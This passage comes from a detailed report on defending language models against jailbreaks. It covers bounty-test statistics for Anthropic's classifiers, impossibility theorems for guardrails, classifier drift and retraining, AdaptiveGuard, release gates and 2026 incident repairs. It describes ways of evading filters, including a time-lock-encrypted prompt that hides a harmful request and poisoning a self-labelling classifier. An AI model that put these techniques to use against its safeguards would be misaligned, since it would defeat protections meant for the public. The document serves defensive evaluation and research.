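| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The ranges come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If tests of a given size produce μ discoveries on average, the probability of exactly k discoveries is:

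e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The final system, the cascade with a probe, had one discovery in 198,000 queries. If the expected number of discoveries were 5.57, one or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.025, one or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both values by 198,000 gives the range of 0.1 to 28 discoveries per million queries.

A true rate of 15 vulnerabilities per million queries would fit all four results. Even if the final system were no better than the oldest one, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap this large between them and the oldest system would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. The newer designs are probably better than the old one, but these counts aren't enough to rank them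 against one another.

The real uncertainty is larger because one person who finds a weakness may report several attacks that use it. If the final system's true rate is 5 per million, Anthropic would need around two million queries, ten times as many as it had, for the whole range to fall below 10 per million, the lower limit for the oldest system.

The tests also used different models. The oldest classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that this should matter little for the first two systems because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

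For the last two tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted more of the money towards universal jailbreaks. These changes should have made discoveries more likely. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which may have encouraged them to send more. Extra queries that add little to the search lower the number of discoveries per query, even if the classifier is no better. The final system received about 114 queries per estimated hour of work, or nearly two a minute, so some participants were probably using scripts.

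The improvement can't be attributed to attack data, because none of the tests compares a classifier trained on jailbreaks with one trained without them. Anthropic used the same method to make the training data for the first two systems but changed the architecture between them. For the later systems, it changed both the architecture and the underlying models again.

Running that comparison with human attackers, assigned at random to the two classifiers, would take roughly 4.6 million queries, nearly three times as many as all four tests combined. This estimate uses a standard approximation, by which an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 18.7 vulnerabilities per million queries to half that rate requires about 65 discoveries.

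### When no universal jailbreak turns up

In the test of the oldest system, four attacks got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level, and the people who wrote them reported an average of 27 hours' work. One attack achieved this against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No attack achieved it against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

That last result is encouraging but weak evidence. At the oldest system's rate, a test with 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 such attacks on average, and about a third of tests that size would produce none.

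The cascade gives a more direct reason for caution, because its clean bounty result did not hold against more capable attackers. Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, even though participants sent nearly three times as many queries as the final system received. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

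The preprint also reports that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This is a poor basis for comparison because the final system had only one discovery, while the oldest had 13. The fastest of 13 would usually be quicker than a single discovery even if both systems were equally hard to break.

### What theory adds

The claim that nobody can defeat a classifier covers every possible prompt, so one working exploit disproves it. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that no finite list of passed tests can establish that a program has no exploit.

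Vassilev (2026) argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the article, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

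The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if someone supplies a valid proof of it. It first assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power:

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes a longer prompt that is still forbidden.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore need a program longer than n bits to produce them.
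3. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for some forbidden prompt. A search program could then go through every prompt and every proof, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepted a proof.
4. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part took 5,000 bits and n were 1,000,000, its length would be about 5,020 bits. It would then produce a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

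The checker can therefore never verify this fact, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

That conclusion goes further than the proof. The proof shows that the checker can't verify how long a program must be to produce the prompt, but a guardrail can recognise a prompt as harmful without knowing this. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because no attack gets past it even though the theorem applies to its checker too. The conclusion is still very plausible for guardrails that let people do useful work, but Vassilev's informal argument that language offers almost limitless ways to hide an intention supports it better than the proof does.

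A second theorem extends the argument to systems that limit the length of a prompt. It assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible prompts. The length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but still far too large for a developer to check them one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses the filter's computing budget to derive a different limit. Its main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set up but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver squares a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

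As a toy example, if n = 33, starting with 2 and squaring ten times modulo 33 gives 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can get there faster by dividing 2^10, or 1,024, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20, and using the remainder, 4, to calculate 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and many more squarings, this shortcut is still quick, but anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings in order.

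In the theorem, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the answer to a puzzle unlocks it. The encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices a language model makes when it writes. The result reads like an ordinary harmless prompt. A specially built main model recovers the hidden text, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

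The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really are slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
- The filter uses much less computation than the main model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a developer with an equally powerful, trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message in.
- The main model follows the special decoding procedure. The theorem proves that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way.

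They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum through a flaw that had looked purely theoretical. Two further theorems largely remove the limit on the filter's speed, but they require the main model to cooperate with attackers through a secret or public key.

The main theorem covers filters that read the prompt without access to the model's internal activity. An output classifier could still catch the specially built model's answer if it were in plain language. Anthropic's probe also falls outside the theorem because it reads internal activity. Neither defense is guaranteed to work, but both make the theorem less of a problem for a layered system than for an input classifier alone.

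Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, even ones that read the prompt and use more computation than the main model. The theorem applies only where harm is difficult to recognise. In their proof, the harm depends on a puzzle so long that an ordinary user couldn't solve it either. A business plan with a hidden damaging effect could fit this condition, but weapons instructions fit it poorly, because a person must be able to read and follow them.

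### What an attack costs

A proof that some code opens a lock applies equally to a padlock with three digits and a safe with twenty. At one guess per second, trying every code would take 17 minutes on the padlock and about three trillion years on the safe.

Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt. Ball and colleagues describe an efficient way to make one, but it works only on a model that decodes the hidden message. Neither result provides an estimate of how long it would take to break a particular commercial system.

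NIST reported in its June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's proof that his practical goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. Tests with human attackers can at least estimate part of that cost. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final Anthropic system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Because they found only one, the 95% range is wide, from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work. The 1,736 hours include the time of everyone who failed, so that figure is closer to the average time per discovery, while the 30 hours show how long a skilled or lucky person might need.

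Some jailbreaks make the main model less accurate, which adds to the attacker's difficulty. The attacker needs more queries, and an amateur may not know which answers are wrong.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how far partial success would get an attacker in a dangerous project with many steps. Based on the results of their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all N steps is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. They conclude that the classifiers could reduce the help available for long projects by several orders of magnitude.

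In the model, success at one step is independent of success at the next. A universal jailbreak would violate this assumption because an attacker could reuse it at every step. People can also retry a failed question or pay someone else to find an answer, so the very small percentages are best read as an illustration.

Attackers can also share the cost of finding a jailbreak. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, 1,736 hours would cost about $87,000, which is too much for most individuals but affordable for a government or a large criminal group. If 1,000 people could use the jailbreak before the developer blocked it, the cost would fall to about $87 each.

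## Updating a deployed classifier as attacks change

The longer a shared jailbreak keeps working, the more people can use it. Suppose two people have a jailbreak on the day it is discovered, and the number doubles every three days. If the developer blocks it after nine days, 16 people will have it, compared with 128 if the developer takes 18 days.

Training is usually a small part of the time it takes to update a classifier. Yang and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard, their small self-updating guardrail, in only 1.5 hours on one graphics card. Finding out that an attack exists, and checking that the update doesn't break something else, can take much longer.

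### The maintenance cycle

Maintaining a classifier involves six steps, though developers describe only some of them in public:

1. Someone notices an attack. This could be an analyst reading stored conversations, a bounty hunter, an outside tester or a user.
2. The developer's staff reproduce the attack on the whole guarded system and judge how harmful the answers are.
3. A language model writes related examples, which should include harmless requests in the same disguise.
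4. The developer retrains the classifier on the new examples and a sample of the old ones.
5. The developer tests the new version on the new attack, on older attacks and on harmless traffic.
6. The developer releases the new version, or rejects it and returns to the training data.

The Rapid Response study showed that a single example can be enough for the third step, at least for close variants. For the second step, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends reproducing both the original attack and variants of it, and trying them on other companies' models.

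Developers can't update a classifier against a new attack until someone discovers it, and successful attacks are hard to spot. The classifier gives the exchange a low score, like ordinary traffic, and the attacker has no reason to report it. Developers therefore need signals that don't depend on the classifier. Anthropic lists several in a 2025 safeguards report, including offline monitoring (a later review of stored conversations), a bug bounty and threat intelligence. But reviewers can recognise only harm that is readable in the log, and bounty hunters look for the kinds of attack that the rules reward.

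A developer can roughly estimate how many attack methods these sources miss from how much their findings overlap. Suppose monitoring finds 20 attack methods in a year and the bounty finds 15, five of which monitoring also found. Monitoring caught a third of the bounty's methods. If it also caught a third of all methods, there were about 60 in total, including about 30 that neither source found. The real number is probably higher, because an attacker who hides from monitoring is also unlikely to enter a bounty.

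### How fast a fixed classifier decays

Most tests of a classifier ignore dates, so they can't show how its performance changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) puts 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts in date order, from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled these by hand because the original labels were unreliable.

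The other 3,000 are simulated. A website called JailbreakChat let users vote on jailbreak templates, and the researchers recovered its vote counts from 188 archived copies. For each day, they drew ten templates. On average, half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. The researchers then combined each template with a different harmful request.

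A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while a version retrained every week with correct labels caught 99.7%. All thresholds were set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts.

Weekly retraining also reached 99.7% when the classifier labelled the new prompts itself, with no human labels after the first month. This works when attacks change slowly, because a new template is similar enough to older ones for last week's classifier to catch it. Training on that template then prepares the classifier for the next small change.

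The dataset favours this result. Its 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 76 templates, so if a template stays popular for three months, it is new to a classifier that is retrained weekly only during the first week. The researchers also dated each template from its peak in votes, which leaves out the period when only a few people knew about it, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. The 5.5% therefore measures how fast public templates drifted in 2023, and an attacker working against a particular classifier could make that classifier fail much sooner.

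### Learning from wrong labels

Self-labelling fails when the classifier starts out too weak. Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment with one week of initial training data instead of a month. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught when the classifier flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

| Retraining | Correct labels | Classifier's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.5% |
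| Monthly | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| Every two months | 99.7% | 96.3% |

The classifier did slightly worse when retrained on its own labels than when it was not retrained at all. A missed jailbreak enters the next training set labeled as harmless, so the update trains the classifier to keep missing it. Longer intervals between updates give attacks more time to change before the classifier labels them. These were single runs, and the fixed classifier's score had a margin of error of about two points in the main experiment, so the comparison with no retraining is uncertain, though the gap between the two kinds of label is clearer.

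Trying to save money by training on only the half of each week's prompts that the classifier was least sure about also made it catch fewer attacks. With a full month of initial data, the share caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. The classifier's own labels are most likely to be wrong on those uncertain prompts.

An attacker could also poison the labels. Someone who sends thousands of harmless requests in one disguise might teach a self-labelling classifier that the disguise is safe, then use that disguise for a harmful request. False reports could get ordinary wording blocked. Piet and colleagues didn't test deliberate poisoning. Sensible precautions would be to limit how many examples any one account can contribute and to keep a set of human-labelled prompts that automatic labelling never changes.

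Slow drift in attacks is also a poor model of what happens when a new kind of attack appears. The researchers tested the continuously updated detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset, and it flagged only 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other.

A second system, active monitoring, was built for such cases. It starts with answers that a moderation tool has marked as harmful. A language model separates the suspected disguise from the request, and the system puts ten other harmful requests into the same disguise. If a test model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the disguise as a jailbreak. It caught 40% of one unfamiliar attack and 59% of the other.

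Active monitoring runs after the model has answered, so it can detect attacks but not block them. It flagged 1% of harmless prompts, which is too many for automatic retraining but could be few enough for analysts to review. It also depends on the moderation tool, which would probably miss an answer in a private code and so never pass it to the later stages.

### AdaptiveGuard

Yang and colleagues look for unfamiliar prompts instead of harmful answers. They built AdaptiveGuard with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service chatbot had replaced a menu of fixed options. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Alongside the verdict, it measures how far each prompt lies from the training data:

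distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity on the prompt, and μ is the average list for safe or unsafe training prompts. Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data varies little. Suppose two unrelated numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a prompt is 3 away from the average on both. The distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and nearly all of it comes from the number that normally varies less.

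AdaptiveGuard measures a prompt's distance from the safe average and from the unsafe average, and keeps the smaller of the two. If that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training prompts, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as unfamiliar. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks. The published precision implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts.

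On a large service that received a million ordinary prompts and 100 new jailbreaks, the detector would flag about 35,000 of the ordinary prompts and 95 of the jailbreaks. A harmless prompt might look unfamiliar just because it is long, as a pasted document would, since Yang and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on prompts of under 100 characters to match what Transurban's customers write. The detector also had some help recognizing jailbreaks, because its training included 17,176 of them from another collection as examples of what should look unfamiliar.

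In AdaptiveGuard, each unfamiliar prompt triggers a small LoRA update, which takes about 0.6 seconds and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The researchers held out 50 prompts of each attack type for testing and fed the rest to the classifier one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Role-play templates needed very few updates, while encoded prompts and translations into Zulu needed more.

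With only two examples to learn from, the classifier may just have become more likely to flag any prompt as unsafe. Every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak already known to be "unsafe", so the updates did not penalize flagging safe prompts. In deployment, someone would also have to label the 3.5% of ordinary prompts that are flagged as unfamiliar.

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues tested the updated classifiers on 640 plain unsafe prompts and 314 plain safe ones. AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 of about 0.85, almost the same as before the updates. When they updated all of its parameters instead of using LoRA, it caught every held-out jailbreak, but its F1 was 0.80 whichever attack it had learned. A classifier that flagged all 954 prompts would also score 0.80, so full fine-tuning had probably taught it to block nearly everything.

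The LoRA version did better than that, but F1 doesn't show how often it blocks safe prompts. On this test set, a classifier would score 0.85 if it caught 74% of the unsafe prompts and blocked no safe ones, or if it caught every unsafe prompt and blocked 71% of the safe ones. The study reports no false-positive rate after the updates and includes no harmless prompts in the ten disguises.

Yang and colleagues also updated one classifier on all ten attacks in turn. After each update, it caught 100% of the attack it had just learned. They take this as evidence that the classifier remembers earlier attacks. But they tested each attack only immediately after its own update, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier could still catch the first attack after learning the tenth.

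### A release gate

A developer can guard against both problems with a release gate, a set of limits that a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. The developer should choose the limits before seeing the results. The numbers below are invented.

| Test | Limit | Current version | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack caught | At least 90% | 12% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
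| Older role-play attacks caught | At least 93% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Older encoded attacks caught | At least 90% | 92% | 94% | 71% | 91% |
| Ordinary traffic flagged | At most 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Harmless requests in the new disguise flagged | At most 5% | 1% | 38% | 4% | 3% |

Candidate A has the best recall on the new attack but blocks too much harmless traffic. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, it would block about 1,300 more of them than the current version. A also flags more than a third of harmless requests in the new disguise (last row), which may explain the increase. Raising A's threshold until it flagged 0.10% of ordinary traffic would make the comparison fairer. If A still caught 90% of the new attack, it might pass that part of the gate, but it would also have to meet the requirement in the last row.

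Candidate B passes every test except the one on older encoded attacks, where recall falls by 21 points. If the developer tested ten older families and looked only at average recall, they would see a drop of about two points. The gate therefore needs a separate limit for each family, and enough prompts in each to distinguish a real drop from chance. B's training set may have contained too few old encoded prompts. If so, the developer could add more and retrain.

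Candidate C catches less of the new attack than A or B, but it is the only one the developer should release. If the developer had tried 50 candidates instead of three, one might have passed by luck, so the developer should test the final choice on prompts that weren't used to select it.

The limits on false positives depend on what the system does with a blocked request. If it refuses, a harmless user gets no answer. If it sends the request to a less capable model instead, the user still gets an answer, though it may be worse, so the developer can accept more false positives.

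### Repairs that developers disclosed in 2026

A well-documented repair in 2026 involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

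Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. The model returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with blocked requests going to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

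The 19 days include negotiations with the government, so they are a poor measure of how long the retraining took. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The post doesn't report results for variants or older attacks, or how much the false-positive rate rose, though Anthropic may well have tested all of these.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. While the model was still offline, CNAS reported that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and that the government stressed the credibility of the people who had reported it. Anthropic later said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

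OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that, before release, the UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked.

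In separate tests with outside attackers, OpenAI retried earlier jailbreaks on later versions of the safeguards. A release gate needs this kind of regression check. The final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that those testers had found and OpenAI had verified.

The card doesn't say whether any of the updates involved retraining a classifier. OpenAI describes the second stage of its cybersecurity monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which it recommends for classifying text against a policy the developer supplies. A developer could fix some weaknesses in such a classifier by editing the policy. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity and covering more of the universal jailbreaks found by automated red teaming.

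A repair can be delayed because outside researchers who find a jailbreak don't know whom to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Since the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic has opened a bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

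### When a repair comes too late

Retraining a classifier after an attack works well enough when each successful attack does limited harm and the developer is likely to hear about it. Most jailbreaks that produce insults or crude scam emails meet both conditions. Even if a hundred succeed before the developer retrains the classifier, blocking the next hundred thousand is still valuable.

Retraining works badly when the classifier lacks the information it needs. More training on answers alone wouldn't have stopped the attacks that renamed chemicals as food flavourings, so Anthropic changed what the classifier reads. After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Staff can then raise the rating if no repair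 is likely soon, which allows for cases where retraining isn't enough.

They can also raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The attacker keeps that output even after the developer repairs the classifier, so a repair within an hour could still be too late. If a service gets 10,000 attempts at something this dangerous and its classifier catches 99.9% of them, about ten still get through.

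For harms of that kind, the developer has to accept more false positives from the start or restrict who can use the model. Anthropic took the first approach with Fable 5, launching it with almost all biology queries blocked because it believed that misuse could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier.

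The update, announced on 7 August, cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement includes no figures for this or for known jailbreaks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.
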